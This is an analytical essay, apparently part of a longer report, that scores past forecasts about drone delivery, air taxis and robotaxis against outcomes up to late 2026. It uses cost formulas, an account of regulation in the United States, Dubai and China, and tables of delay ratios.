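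*Amazon Drone Delivery Was Supposed to Start By 2018* (Austin, 2021) collects more general doubts. In it, the engineering professor Costa Samaras asks whether people want hundreds or thousands of drones over their cities. He also points out that short flights require a company to stock the same phone in several warehouses instead of one, which adds to costs and energy use. He favours using drones in rural areas, together with trucks. That proposal has held up less well than his point about warehouses. So far companies have mostly avoided the countryside, because a drone with a seven-mile range cannot reach enough customers there.

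### What a delivery costs

A person can deliver parcels by van quite cheaply, because one driver carries many of them on one trip. A drone usually carries one order and then flies home. Its labour cost therefore depends on how many drones one person can supervise:

*Labour cost per delivery* = *w* / (*n* × *d*)

Here *w* is the hourly wage and *n* is the number of machines per worker, as for robotaxis, and *d* is the number of deliveries each drone makes in an hour. Suppose an operator costs $30 an hour and each drone makes two deliveries an hour, allowing time for loading and charging. With one drone per operator, labour costs 30 / (1 × 2) = $15 a delivery. With 20 drones per operator, it costs 30 / (20 × 2) = 75 cents.

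The table compares these with two kinds of human delivery at the same wage. The speeds are illustrative.

| Who or what delivers | Deliveries per worker-hour | Labour cost per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| One drone per operator | 2 | $15.00 |
| Courier with one takeaway order at a time | 2.5 | $12.00 |
| Van driver on a full round | 20 | $1.50 |
| Twenty drones per operator | 40 | $0.75 |

An operator who must watch a single drone costs more per delivery than a courier. Once one operator can supervise 20 drones, the labour for each delivery costs far less than a courier's but only 75 cents less than the van's, and the aircraft, batteries, maintenance and insurance could cost many times that saving. Drones are therefore much more likely to replace couriers carrying hot meals than vans full of parcels. A forecaster who compared drones only with vans would have missed the market where drones had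 the largest advantage.

The formula leaves out people who work at the site. DroneXL reported in December 2024 that Amazon's site in Tolleson, Arizona, could launch only seven drones an hour. If five people worked there at $30 an hour, their wages would add about $21 to the cost of each delivery, no matter how few people supervised the flights. At 70 launches an hour, the same crew would add about $2.

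Published estimates of the full cost are scarce. DroneXL cites an internal projection of $63 per package by 2025, while Amazon was charging Prime members $9.99. If that projection was right, Amazon lost about $53 on each delivery. By August 2026 it had cut the fee to $2.99 and made delivery free for Prime members who spent at least $50. The lower fee could mean that costs have fallen sharply, or just that Amazon is willing to lose money to grow. Subscriptions from over 200 million Prime members also help to cover the cost of delivery, so Amazon's prices are poor evidence of what the drones cost.

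Development costs make volume even more important. Spread over one million deliveries a year for ten years, $2 billion comes to $200 a delivery. DroneXL reports that Amazon aims to make 500 million deliveries a year by 2029. At that volume, $4 from each delivery could repay the $2 billion in one year. To reach the 2029 goal from 4,300 deliveries a day, Amazon would have to increase its volume more than 300-fold.

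### American rules from 2012 to 2026

In 2012 Congress told the FAA to bring drones into the national airspace by September 2015. When Bezos's broadcast aired, the FAA still prohibited commercial flights. Its first general rule for small commercial drones took effect in August 2016, eleven months late, and still required someone to keep the drone in sight.

The FAA then spent years learning from individual projects. The FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes a pilot programme that ran from 2017 to 2020. The government approved ten projects for it in May 2018, none of them Amazon's. A second programme ended in 2025 with a longer list of known problems than it had at the start. Daleo's *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (2026) reports that its successor will study flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across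 borders.

In 2024, Congress gave the FAA four months to propose a rule on drone flights beyond visual line of sight. The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025, almost eleven months late. The final rule was still under review on 3 December 2026, four days before it was due.

One remaining dispute is whether drones or piloted aircraft must give way. Many aircraft broadcast their position in a signal that drones can pick up, but some small planes do not. Ryan explains that the proposal would make pilots without such equipment yield to drones in some circumstances, with exceptions near airports, in busy airspace and over the most crowded areas. The FAA reopened public comments on this in January, and a government audit later found gaps in the agency's plans for avoiding collisions. If the FAA dropped the idea, drone companies would need sensors that can detect aircraft that don't broadcast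 their position. Amazon already has such a system, but the requirement would make other companies' drones more expensive.

Companies can fly under waivers without waiting for the final rule. In 2021 Milind Dawande, a professor of operations management, told Austin that "the bottleneck is the regulatory framework", and Wing's chief executive also named the FAA as a hurdle. They were right that Wing, which then had a single site in the United States, needed more permission to grow there. But most of the growth since then has come from exceptions to the old rules, so any forecast that drone delivery could not spread until the general rule was final has proved wrong.

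### Countries that gave permission earlier

Zipline, an American drone company, started delivering blood to hospitals in Rwanda in October 2016 and expanded to Ghana in 2019. Its drones were small planes that dropped parcels by parachute. The Rwandan government was both the customer and the authority that allowed the flights, so Zipline did not have to persuade a sceptical regulator to allow consumer deliveries. A patient who needs blood at a hospital served by bad roads also gains far more from a fast delivery than someone ordering household goods.

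Wing began delivering coffee, bread and roast chickens in Logan, a suburban city in Australia, in 2019. By August 2021 it had made 100,000 deliveries across all its locations, but in the United States it served only one town, in Virginia. This is good evidence that American rules delayed Wing, because its drones were already making routine suburban deliveries elsewhere.

However, the countries that first permitted drone delivery are no longer far ahead, which suggests that permission was not the only obstacle. Popa (2026), in *Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic*, reports that Zipline had passed 2.5 million deliveries by July 2026, one million of them in the previous year, so it had made about 1.5 million in its first nine years or so. According to Dina (2026), in *Zipline nearly triples its value to $21.5bn as Walmart adds 300 sites*, Zipline made more than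 a million deliveries in the Dallas-Fort Worth area alone between January and early November 2026, about two thirds as many as the whole company had made in those nine years.

Drone delivery began in places that permitted it early, but the size of the market had more to do with where it grew. Rwanda and Ghana have a limited number of hospitals, and low wages there make it harder for drones to save money on ordinary deliveries. Dallas has millions of suburban households that already pay people to bring them food.

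Zipline could not have opened its Dallas service in 2016 even with the FAA's permission, because it did not unveil the drone it flies there until 2023. That drone hovers and lowers the parcel on a line. Zipline's earlier drone dropped parcels by parachute, which suits a hospital with a clear space outside much better than a small garden next to a road. American regulators probably delayed Wing by several years. Earlier permission would have made less difference to Zipline's home deliveries, unless it had led the company to develop the second drone sooner.

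Wing's deliveries in 2026 are harder to count. *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service* (sUAS News, 2026) gives the company's running total as "well over one million" by June, but no figure for the year. Wing plans to deliver from more than 270 Walmart shops and reach 40 million Americans by 2027. *Walmart expands drone delivery to 2 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that more than 3 million customers had access in October 2026, so Wing would have to multiply its reach by about 13 by the end of 2027. Access is also easy to increase, since households count whether or not they order anything.

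### What remains after permission

Demand does not seem to be the main problem. Zipline's median order in October arrived 19 minutes after checkout, and delivery sales at a group of its longest-standing restaurant partners rose 26 per cent between March and October. Zipline says its drones accounted for 80 per cent of the increase. These are the company's own figures for restaurants it selected, and partners who disliked the service had presumably left. Walmart, which has seen the orders, has agreed to add 300 sites to the present 21, and that is stronger evidence of demand.

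Range is a bigger limitation. A drone that can deliver up to 7.5 miles from its site covers about 177 square miles. Doubling the range would quadruple that area, so a company could serve the same region with roughly a quarter as many sites. Until then, each new suburb needs its own stock, chargers, staff and local approval. Drones also need a safe place to leave the parcel. Josh Lowitz, a retail researcher who visited Amazon's drone laboratory, told Herrera that Amazon's drones need a drop-off area with a 10-foot radius, which rules out most people in flats.

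Noise will get harder to manage as the service grows. Amazon compares the noise of its drones to that of an idling delivery truck, but one truck can serve a whole street in a single visit. A site that makes 1,000 deliveries in a 12-hour day has 2,000 takeoffs and landings, or about one every 22 seconds. Neighbors may put up with ten a day and object strongly to 2,000, so a trial without complaints is weak evidence of what they will accept later.

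Uber and Zipline are aiming for a million deliveries a day by 2029. Zipline's factory can build up to 20,000 aircraft a year, so if each one makes 50 deliveries a day, a single year's production would be enough. The sites are a much bigger problem. Even if Zipline operated from all 321 Walmart sites, each would have to handle about 3,100 deliveries a day, nearly as many as the entire Dallas-Fort Worth area averaged in 2026. To approach the target, Zipline will need thousands of restaurants and shops to install places where drones can collect orders.

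## Air taxis: the forecasts and what happened

On 27 October 2016, Uber published its paper on a city network of air taxis. Insurance Journal's *Uber Aims High* (2016) gave the forecast in its headline as on-demand, unmanned commuter aircraft in ten years. By October 2026, ten years later, none of the leading developers had opened a ticketed service to the public.

Uber planned to supply the passengers and the app, while manufacturers would supply the aircraft and cities would allow the landing sites. AOPA, the American pilots' association, quoted an interview in which Mark Moore, then an adviser at NASA, welcomed Uber as "a company ready to buy these vehicles". By 2019 Moore was a director of engineering at Uber.

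### Launch dates

In its September 2017 issue, the helicopter magazine *Vertiflite* asked whether Uber could fly in Dallas-Fort Worth and Dubai in 2020, as the company had repeatedly said it would. Swartz (2017), in *From the Ground Up*, noted how widely Uber had promoted its plan to manufacturers, property companies and regulators. Uber later said it would hold demonstrations in 2020 and begin paid flights in 2023, with Dallas, Los Angeles and Melbourne as the first cities. It gave its air taxi division to Joby in December 2020, without having put an aircraft into service.

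The table scores the first version of each forecast, as of early December 2026.

| Forecaster | Date | What the forecast promised | What happened | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai's transport authority | February 2017 | Passengers in pilotless Chinese aircraft from July 2017 | Not yet | at least 21 |
| Uber | April 2017 | Demonstration flights in Dubai in 2020 | Joby, June 2025 | about 2.2 |
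| Uber | May 2018 | Paid flights in 2023 | Not yet | at least 1.5 |
| Joby and Archer | February 2021 | Paid flights in 2024 | Not yet | at least 1.5 |
| Joby | February 2024 | Paid flights in Dubai by early 2026 | Not yet | at least 1.3 |

The result in the second row depends on whose aircraft counts. If any company's does, the forecast of an air taxi demonstration in Dubai by 2020 came true almost at once, when Volocopter, a German start-up, flew an empty two-seater there in September 2017. But Uber meant its own partners, and Joby is the fairest stand-in for them.

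Joby and Archer have repeatedly postponed paid flights, but the promised wait has become shorter. In February 2021 paid flights were supposed to be at most 3.9 years away. Both companies now say 2027, which is at most 1.1 years away. The wait has therefore shrunk by 2.8 years in 5.8 years, or about half a year per year. If that continued, paid flights would begin around early 2029, after the Los Angeles Olympics for which Archer is preparing. This estimate is crude because it uses only two points, but it is probably a better guide than the latest announcement.

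### How the fare was supposed to fall

Robotics 24/7's *Uber Looks to Future On-Demand Transportation with Air Vertical Takeoff & Landing* reprints a passage in which Uber's paper relies on the loop that Sweetman doubts, between higher production and lower costs. More passengers would also keep each aircraft busier and fill more of its seats. Uber pointed out that its car business had grown in much the same way, but without the savings in manufacturing. That difference matters because Uber's drivers brought cars that factories were already making by the million.

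At its 2018 conference, Uber said it expected to charge $5.73 per passenger mile at launch, $1.86 soon afterwards and 44 cents in the long run. Head (2019) reports in *Here's why Uber thinks eVTOL air taxis will be affordable* that, a year later, Moore put near-term operating costs at around $700 per flight hour, at least 35 per cent below those of a single-engine helicopter that flies as often.

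The cost per passenger mile is roughly:

*C* = (*F*/*H* + *r* + *p*) / (*m* × *s*)

Here *F* is the price of the aircraft, *H* the hours it flies over its lifetime, *r* the hourly cost of energy, batteries, upkeep and insurance, and *p* the hourly cost of the pilot. *m* is the average speed and *s* the number of paying passengers.

A cost of $700 an hour could plausibly consist of $200 for the aircraft ($3 million spread over 15,000 flying hours), $200 for the pilot and $300 for everything else. Flying 15,000 hours in ten years would take about 25 ten-minute flights every day. If the aircraft averages 120 miles an hour with three of its four passenger seats filled, a passenger mile costs 700 / (120 × 3) = $1.94, close to Uber's second figure. The table changes one assumption at a time.

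| Assumption changed | Cost per passenger mile |
|---|---|
| None | $1.94 |
| Two passengers instead of three | $2.92 |
| Aircraft costs $6 million, because few are built | $2.50 |
| About eight flights a day instead of 25 | $3.06 |
| No pilot | $1.39 |

Removing the pilot saves 55 cents, while losing one passenger in three costs 97 cents. No single change comes close to reaching 44 cents. To meet that forecast, the company would have to remove the pilot, sell the pilot's seat, keep three quarters of the five seats filled, buy the aircraft for $600,000 and cut the other running costs almost in half. Each of these changes may be possible on its own.

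The calculation also leaves out the cost of landing sites. A ten-minute flight with three passengers provides 60 passenger miles, so a $60 landing charge adds $1 per passenger mile.

### Market forecasts

NASA commissioned two studies of air taxis, both published in November 2018. They based their conclusions on cost, infrastructure and rules, and they are more careful than the figures people usually quote from them suggest.

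Reiche, Goyal and colleagues (2018), in *Urban Air Mobility Market Study*, estimated that airport shuttles and air taxis could at best be a $500 billion market in the United States. This assumed that passengers could fly at any time between any two places, regardless of weather or the number of landing sites. When the researchers allowed for regulation, weather, infrastructure and public opinion, their estimate of the near-term market fell to $2.5 billion. They also did not think electric air ambulances would be viable, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NASA urban air mobility studies point to USD500 billion market*.

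"Near term" has no specific date, so nobody can calculate a delay ratio. Eight years later, revenue from paying passengers is still about zero, so even the smaller figure looks optimistic.

*Urban Air Mobility (UAM) Market Study* (Hasan, 2018) distinguished an "air metro", which flies between fixed stops, from an air taxi, which picks people up close to where they are. According to eVTOL News, the study concluded that parcel drones and the air metro could be commercially viable by 2030, but that a widespread air taxi market by then was "unlikely" because of the high investment costs. It allowed for exceptions on routes serving many rich people, such as Manhattan to the suburbs.

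The skeptical half of this forecast will almost certainly prove correct. It deserves less credit than it seems to when compared with Uber's forecast, because Uber's 2023 date was for a first service in three cities, and both forecasts could have come true. The optimistic half is at risk of failing, because two thirds of the forecast period has passed and the first air metro, in Dubai, has yet to open.

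Financial forecasters were bolder. In December 2018 the bank Morgan Stanley estimated that the addressable market for autonomous aircraft would be $1.5 trillion by 2040. NEXA (2019), an aviation consultancy, quoted that figure on a slide with the question "Reality or Hype?" In 2021 Morgan Stanley cut the 2040 figure to about $1 trillion and added a forecast of $9 trillion for 2050. An addressable market is what companies could sell if things went well, so even in 2040 it will be hard to tell whether the bank was right.

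Brooks reports that the research firm PitchBook forecast $1.5 billion in air taxi revenue for 2025, and that the actual figure was zero. At $100 a fare, $1.5 billion would have required 15 million passengers.

### Can batteries lift the load?

The main capability-based doubt concerns batteries. Jet fuel holds roughly 50 times as much energy per kilogram, and although an electric motor wastes much less of it, a large gap remains. Hovering makes this worse, because the aircraft has to hold itself up by pushing air downwards with no help from its wings. The least power that can do this is:

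*P* = *W*^(3/2) / √(2ρ*S*)

*W* is the aircraft's weight, ρ is the density of the air and *S* is the total area the rotors sweep. Larger rotors need less power because they move more air at a lower speed.

Take an aircraft of 2,400 kilograms whose rotors sweep 40 square metres. The formula gives about 365 kilowatts, and real rotors would need something like 520. Flying on its wings at 150 miles an hour, the same aircraft might need 165. If batteries make up 30 per cent of its weight and store 200 watt-hours per kilogram, they hold 144 kilowatt-hours, which it would use as follows:

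- Two minutes of hovering take about 17 kilowatt-hours.
- A reserve for 30 minutes of further flight takes about 82.
- The remaining 45 or so are enough to fly about 40 miles.

A short trip across a city is physically possible, and Joby has flown between two sites in the Emirates. But a battery that has lost a fifth of its capacity still has to cover the hovering and the reserve, which leaves enough for only 14 miles, almost two thirds less than a new battery. This is why Sweetman's point about replacing batteries every year matters so much for the fare. A battery that stores 10 per cent more would add about 13 miles, which supports the optimists.

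This problem was much worse for some designs than for others. Lilium, another German start-up, used about 30 small fans instead of a few large propellers. With a tenth of the rotor area, the aircraft in the example would need about 3.2 times as much power to hover.

### Landing sites, noise and the time saved

Dubai has done more than any other city to prepare for air taxis. Browning (2026) reports in *Dubai certifies second vertiport for Joby air taxi service* that the Emirati aviation authority has approved landing sites beside the main airport and at Dubai Marina. The company that runs them says its staff are trained and it could receive an air taxi today. A city that wants the service can evidently build landing sites before the aircraft is ready, so skeptics who expected a shortage of sites to hold back the first routes were wrong about Dubai.

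But two sites are far from a network. The Marina site can handle 21,000 landings a year, or 84,000 passengers if every aircraft arrives with four on board. *Dubai targets first half of 2027 for commercial air taxi launch* (Christou, 2026) says the service will start with two aircraft. If each makes ten flights a day with four passengers, they will carry 80 people a day. If each site costs $1 million a year to run, the sites alone would add about $68 to every ticket. Busier sites would be cheaper per passenger, but at full capacity the Marina would have 115 take-offs and landings a day, next door to a university.

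The time saved is also easy to exaggerate. The flight should take under ten minutes, compared with about 35 by road. A passenger who needs ten minutes to reach the landing site, ten to check in and board, and five to leave at the other end saves almost no time. Travellers coming off a plane at the airport gain the most, which is presumably why the first route starts there.

### Joby and Archer in late 2026

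Joby and Archer, the two American leaders, had both hoped to carry passengers before 2027. Ryan (2026), in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*, reports that Joby had planned to start by the end of 2026 under the FAA's pilot programme for uncertified aircraft. It has already made demonstration flights in Texas and Florida under the programme. The programme may let Joby carry passengers before its aircraft is certified, but Joby's policy chief told investors that paid flights would still depend on "substantial" progress in the test flights the FAA requires for certification.

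Joby has entered the last of the five stages of type certification but has not announced a completion date. It expects to train the FAA's pilots and do more of its own test flying in the first half of 2027. The FAA's pilots will begin their evaluation flights only after that.

Dubai's schedule looks tight. EconoTimes' *Dubai Sets Provisional Q2 2027 Target for Air-Taxi Service* (2026) reports a provisional start between April and June 2027. Dubai's transport authority has said flights could begin before the FAA finishes certifying Joby's aircraft, with the Emirati regulator using FAA-validated data. But on Joby's own timetable, FAA pilots will have flown the aircraft little or not at all by June, so the Emirati regulator would have to rely heavily on its own judgement or accept a later date.

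Archer is further behind. In November the FAA gave it a certificate for demonstration flights in Los Angeles, and AIN's *Archer's Midnight eVTOL Prototype Makes First Flight in Los Angeles* (2026) describes a piloted loop around Hawthorne Airport. The certificate covers only conventional take-offs and landings on a runway. As of mid-November, Archer had not yet made a piloted flight that took off vertically and then switched to flying on the wings, the manoeuvre that distinguishes its aircraft from a small aeroplane. It aimed to do this by the end of the year.

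Paperwork alone therefore doesn't explain Archer's delay. Its chief executive plans to be the first passenger in 2027, and the company then wants to carry others under a similar demonstration certificate. American rules bar experimental aircraft of this kind from carrying paying passengers, so those flights would not count as a paid public service.

Lilium and Volocopter ran out of money before they got this far. Lilium filed for insolvency in late 2024, found a rescuer and failed again in February 2025. Volocopter had promised to carry passengers at the Paris Olympics in the summer of 2024, but gave only demonstrations and filed for insolvency that December. The owner of an Austrian aircraft maker later bought it. Neither insolvency shows that the aircraft could not have worked, because a company in certification has to pay its engineers for years without selling a ticket, and a delay that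 sets a rich company back two years can bankrupt a poorer one.

### EHang and the Chinese regulator

China was the first country to approve an air taxi. In October 2023 its aviation authority gave a type certificate to the EH216-S, a pilotless two-seater with 16 rotors made by the Chinese company EHang. Certificates for production and for individual aircraft followed, and in March 2025 a joint venture in the city of Hefei received one of the country's first operating certificates for pilotless passenger flights. Yan (2026), in *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*, lists these as all the certificates the venture needed.

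More than three years after the type certificate, the public still cannot buy a ticket in China. EHang had announced that it would start selling tickets in Guangzhou and Hefei in March 2026. A reporter for Ifeng Anhui's *亿航智能裁员风波背后* (2026) went to the Hefei site in July and found none on sale. Current flights carry employees, invited customers and journalists. They take off and land at the same spot, according to Dawan News' *科幻成真！合肥骆岗公园“空中飞的”开展商业化试运行* (2026), so they are sightseeing trips and do not replace road journeys.

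In late June a piloted light aircraft crashed in China. The crash did not involve EHang, but regulators became more cautious about the whole industry, and approval in Hefei was delayed. EHang withdrew its revenue forecast of 600 million yuan for the year and did not issue a new one, according to Wu's *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (2026). Its first-half revenue had been 17.3 per cent of that target, according to Caixin's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026). By the autumn, Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* was calling the situation an "indefinite regulatory stall".

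EHang's founder says that neither the technology nor its safety is the problem. The joint venture's head of legal affairs gave Dawan News a more convincing account. He said that an airworthiness certificate proves the aircraft meets its design standard, but nobody has run a service like this before, so the company has to work out training, insurance, maintenance and emergency plans from scratch.

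EHang's flight record also supports some caution. The company counts nearly 100,000 safe flights by this family of aircraft. By the rule used earlier for self-driving cars, that many flights without a serious accident gives 95 per cent confidence that the accident rate is below about one in 33,000 flights. At 100 flights a day, that could still mean a serious accident about every 11 months. Just after heavy news coverage of an unrelated crash, a regulator might reasonably want more evidence before the public starts paying to fly.

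| Regulator | Air taxis approved | Who can fly in December 2026 | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | EH216-S, in 2023, and one other | Invited passengers in the EH216-S, on sightseeing loops | Permission to sell tickets, with no date |
| United States | None | Test and demonstration pilots | FAA test flights of Joby's aircraft in 2027 |
| United Arab Emirates | None | Joby's test pilots | Approval of Joby's aircraft; paid flights targeted for the second quarter of 2027 |

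China is three years ahead in certification, but passengers are no closer to being able to buy a ticket there than in the other two countries. China approved the design early and then held back the service, while the United States is holding back approval of the design. The designs also differ too much for a clean comparison of the regulators' speed. The EH216-S flies about 30 kilometres and has no wings, so it never has to change from hovering to winged flight.

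EHang has the production capacity for Uber's loop, but few reasons to use it without ticket sales. The company began trial production in late 2025 at an enlarged plant designed to build 1,000 aircraft a year, and delivered 39 EH216-series aircraft in the first half of 2026.

### How far the case tests autonomy

Joby and Archer use pilots, and Uber's 2016 plan also called for them at first, so problems with autonomy did not cause their delays. A forecaster who doubted only that software could fly the aircraft would have had no reason to expect those delays.

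EHang is the exception, because its aircraft carry people with no pilot on board. Its flights in Hefei resemble Waymo's early driverless service in Chandler, where the company chose its riders in advance. But the aircraft follows a fixed loop above a park, with no cyclists, roadworks or delivery trucks in its way, which is much easier for software than driving across San Francisco. A forecaster who expected pilotless passenger flights by 2026 was right, though the flights were not open for anyone to book.

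## Which kind of forecast did better overall

Friction-based forecasters have a better record than capability-based ones, mostly because more of them were doubters. Finding out whether their reasoning helped requires comparing the two groups separately among optimists and among doubters.

The table pools 29 forecasts about cars, drones and air taxis that are specific enough to compare. Some of the labels are debatable. Companies often named a launch date without giving an argument, and the table treats these dates as capability-based because the company was mainly claiming that its machine would work. Uber's dates count as friction-based because its plan depended on cheap fares and mass production. Litman's entry is his 2013 forecast because the table counts only the first version of a repeated forecast. The table leaves out forecasts with no usable date, such as Levy and Murnane's doubts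 about left turns, and Brooks's forecasts about what city governments would do. A dash replaces the ratio for a no-earlier-than forecast that still stands, because the ratio would not measure an error.

| Forecaster | Year | Main reason | Outlook | Milestone | Date given | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, Google | 2012 | Capability | Hopeful | Paid service | 2017 | 2020 | 1.6 |
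| Urmson, Google | 2015 | Capability | Hopeful | Paid service | 2019 | 2020 | 1.2 |
| Wang Jin, Baidu | 2015 | Capability | Hopeful | Many places | 2020 | Not yet | at least 2.1 |
| Musk, cross-country trip | 2016 | Capability | Hopeful | Many places | 2018 | Not yet | at least 5.4 |
| Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Capability | Hopeful | Large share | 2021 | Not yet | at least 2.0 |
| Ford | 2016 | Capability | Hopeful | Paid service | 2021 | Not yet | at least 1.9 |
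| Christiano | 2016 | Capability | Hopeful | Many places | 2023 | 2026 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Honda, level 3 car | 2017 | Capability | Hopeful | None of the five | 2020 | 2021 | 1.1 |
| McKinsey | 2017 | Capability | Hopeful | Paid service | 2022 | 2020 | 0.7 |
| Dubai's transport authority | 2017 | Capability | Hopeful | Paid service | 2017 | Not yet | at least 21 |
| Musk, million robotaxis | 2019 | Capability | Hopeful | Many places | 2020 | Not yet | at least 4.5 |
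| Wilke, Amazon | 2019 | Capability | Hopeful | Paid service | 2020 | 2022 | 3.5 |
| Joby and Archer | 2021 | Capability | Hopeful | Paid service | 2024 | Not yet | at least 1.5 |
| Uber, Dubai flights | 2017 | Friction | Hopeful | Demonstration | 2020 | 2025 | 2.2 |
| Arbib and Seba | 2017 | Friction | Hopeful | Large share | 2030 | Not yet due | at least 0.7 |
| Uber, paid flights | 2018 | Friction | Hopeful | Paid service | 2023 | Not yet | at least 1.5 |
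| Shladover | 2016 | Capability | Doubtful | Many places | 2075 | Not yet due | at least 0.2 |
| Brooks, Tesla's Cybercab | 2026 | Capability | Doubtful | Paid service | 2028 or later | 2026 | at most 0.33 |
| Litman | 2013 | Friction | Doubtful | Paid service | 2020s or 2030s | 2020 | 0.3 to 1.1 |
| Fortune | 2017 | Friction | Doubtful | Paid service | 2027 or later | 2020 | at most 0.32 |
| Brooks, marked stops | 2018 | Friction | Doubtful | Paid service | 2022 or later | Held | – |
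| Brooks, any address | 2018 | Friction | Doubtful | Paid service | 2032 or later | 2024 | 0.46 |
| Brooks, ten cities | 2018 | Friction | Doubtful | Many places | 2025 or later | Held | – |
| Brooks, fifty cities | 2018 | Friction | Doubtful | Many places | 2028 or later | Not yet due | – |
| Hasan | 2018 | Friction | Doubtful | Many places | After 2030 | Not yet due | – |
| Soper and Day | 2022 | Friction | Doubtful | Paid service | 2024 or later | 2022 | at most 0.35 |
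| Bezos, Amazon | 2013 | Mixed | Hopeful | Paid service | 2017 or 2018 | 2022 | 1.8 to 2.3 |
| Templeton | 2013 | Mixed | Hopeful | Paid service | 2026 | Not yet | just above 1 |
| Kesteloo | 2018 | Mixed | Hopeful | Many places | 2025 | About 2025 | about 1 |

### Optimism or reasoning?

Excluding mixed forecasts, friction-based forecasters were right in three of the eight cases with a known outcome, and capability-based forecasters in one of 14. This difference nearly disappears when hopeful and doubtful forecasts are counted separately.

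| | Right | Wrong | Not yet due | Size of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful, capability-based | 1 | 12 | 0 | Median ratio at least 1.9 |
| Hopeful, friction-based | 0 | 2 | 1 | Median ratio at least 1.9 |
| Doubtful, capability-based | 0 | 1 | 1 | At most 0.33 |
| Doubtful, friction-based | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.46 or less |

All three correct friction-based forecasts were doubtful, while 13 of the 14 capability-based forecasts were hopeful. Hopeful forecasters nearly always named a date that was too early, whichever way they reasoned. (The medians in the table include only forecasts that have fallen due.)

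Doubters were right more often, but their mistakes were at least as large. The four doubters who were proved wrong each predicted a wait more than twice as long as the actual one. Doubters also had an easier task, because a forecast that something won't happen before a certain date is wrong only if it happens sooner.

### First service and spread

One might expect doubts about capability to best predict the first service, which depends on whether the machine works, and doubts about cost and permits to best predict how widely services spread, which depends on both.

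The record supports the part of this idea about friction. Forecasters whose doubts were about friction were right twice and wrong three times on paid service. Of their three forecasts about service in many places, one has held and the other two probably will. The hopeful forecasters also did worse on spread than on paid service. Their median ratio was at least 2.1 for service in many places or a large share of trips, compared with at least 1.6 for paid service.

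Friction-based reasoning may not be why these forecasts did better, though. Widespread use always comes after the first service, so any forecast that doubts it can look right for longer. Shladover doubted the technology, and his forecast about cars that can drive anywhere hasn't been proven wrong yet either.

There is almost no evidence on the other half. The only dated doubt about whether the technology was capable of a first service is Brooks's remark about the Cybercab, which was wrong.

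### Changing the labels

There are so few hopeful friction-based forecasts that which kind of reasoning looks better depends on how a handful of them are labelled. The next table gives the median ratio of the hopeful forecasts that have fallen due, with the number of forecasts in brackets. All the medians except the 1.0 are lower bounds.

| Change | Capability-based | Friction-based |
|---|---|---|
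| None | 1.9 (13) | 1.9 (2) |
| Mixed forecasts count as friction-based | 1.9 (13) | 1.5 (5) |
| Mixed forecasts count as capability-based | 1.8 (16) | 1.9 (2) |
| Uber's forecasts count as capability-based | 1.9 (15) | none |
| Without promises by companies and public authorities | 1.0 (2) | none |

Excluding promises made by people announcing a product changes the comparison most. The only optimists left are then Christiano and McKinsey, both outsiders, whose forecasts were within a factor of about 1.5. No doubters are excluded, so the outside optimists look more accurate than the doubters who were wrong. But two forecasts are very few, and Arbib and Seba, who were also outsiders, will almost certainly add a very large error in 2030.

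The results also depend on which city had the first real service. If it was San Francisco in 2024 instead of the Phoenix suburbs in 2020, Brin's ratio rises from 1.6 to 2.4. McKinsey's rises from 0.7 to 1.4, so the only correct hopeful forecast becomes a miss. Fortune's improves from at most 0.32 to at most 0.7. A stricter standard for real service therefore makes the doubters look better.

The sample is also far less varied than you would expect from 29 rows. Ten of the forecasts depend on when Waymo opened its services. Brooks made half of the ten doubtful forecasts, and Uber made both of the hopeful friction-based ones whose deadlines have passed. Even if half of all such forecasts came true, two picked at random would both fail a quarter of the time. The sample also favours notorious failures and advertised successes. The table can show that hopeful companies named dates that were too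 early, but it cannot rank the two kinds of reasoning.

### What the experts expected

Surveys avoid some of this selection, because the organiser records every answer before anyone knows the outcome. For *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems*, Underwood questioned twenty specialists in robotics, cars and transport over three rounds, showing them the group's anonymous answers between rounds. In 2014, their median forecasts were 2018 for a car that drives itself on freeways with a driver ready to take over, 2025 for a car that can handle some city streets and make itself safe if the driver does not respond, and 2030 for full automation.

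The experts got the order wrong. Honda's level 3 car of 2021 gives the freeway forecast a ratio of about 1.7, though it went on sale in Japan and the experts were asked about the American market. Waymo was already driving the public around suburban streets without a driver by October 2020. If that counts as the city system, the ratio is about 0.6. The match is imperfect because Underwood's question described a car with someone in the driver's seat, but the panel clearly did not expect a company to run driverless taxis in one district before carmakers got freeway driving to work.

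More than 200 people at the 2014 Automated Vehicles Symposium answered the same questions, and their median forecasts for city driving and full automation matched the panel's. This is weak confirmation, because Underwood had shown them the panel's medians first. He told University of Michigan–Dearborn's *The road ahead* (2014) that he was surprised how few people said any of the systems would never arrive. The panel gave nine "never" answers in the first round and only one in the last, probably in part because panelists had seen everyone else's answers.

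Underwood also asked which barriers would be hardest to overcome, which could have helped to separate the two kinds of reasoning. However, he describes a scale from 1 for the hardest barrier to 5 for the easiest, then lists technology first with an average of 4.88, so it is unclear whether the panel thought technology the hardest barrier or the easiest. The symposium audience ranked legal liability first and technology fourth. CIOL's *Legal or user nod a bigger bump than tech for driverless cars* reported a similar view among more than 200 people in the field.

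McKinsey has repeated its survey of industry leaders, so its results show how expectations moved. According to McKinsey's *What’s next for autonomous vehicles?*, the 75 executives who answered in 2021 expected robotaxis at scale in 2026 or later. Two years later, McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* put this at 2030 and found that dates had slipped by two to three years on average. In the 2025 survey, McKinsey's *Where to next?*, they had slipped by another one to two years, with robotaxis at large scale worldwide now due in 2030 "rather than 2029". (The 2023 article had already said 2030, so one of the two is mistaken about the earlier result.)

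In 2021, the experts in McKinsey's articles expected large-scale robotaxis to be at least five years away. In 2025 they still expected a five-year wait, although Waymo had grown from one suburban area to five cities in the meantime. Either the experts kept underestimating the remaining work, or their idea of "large scale", which the articles do not define, grew along with the industry.

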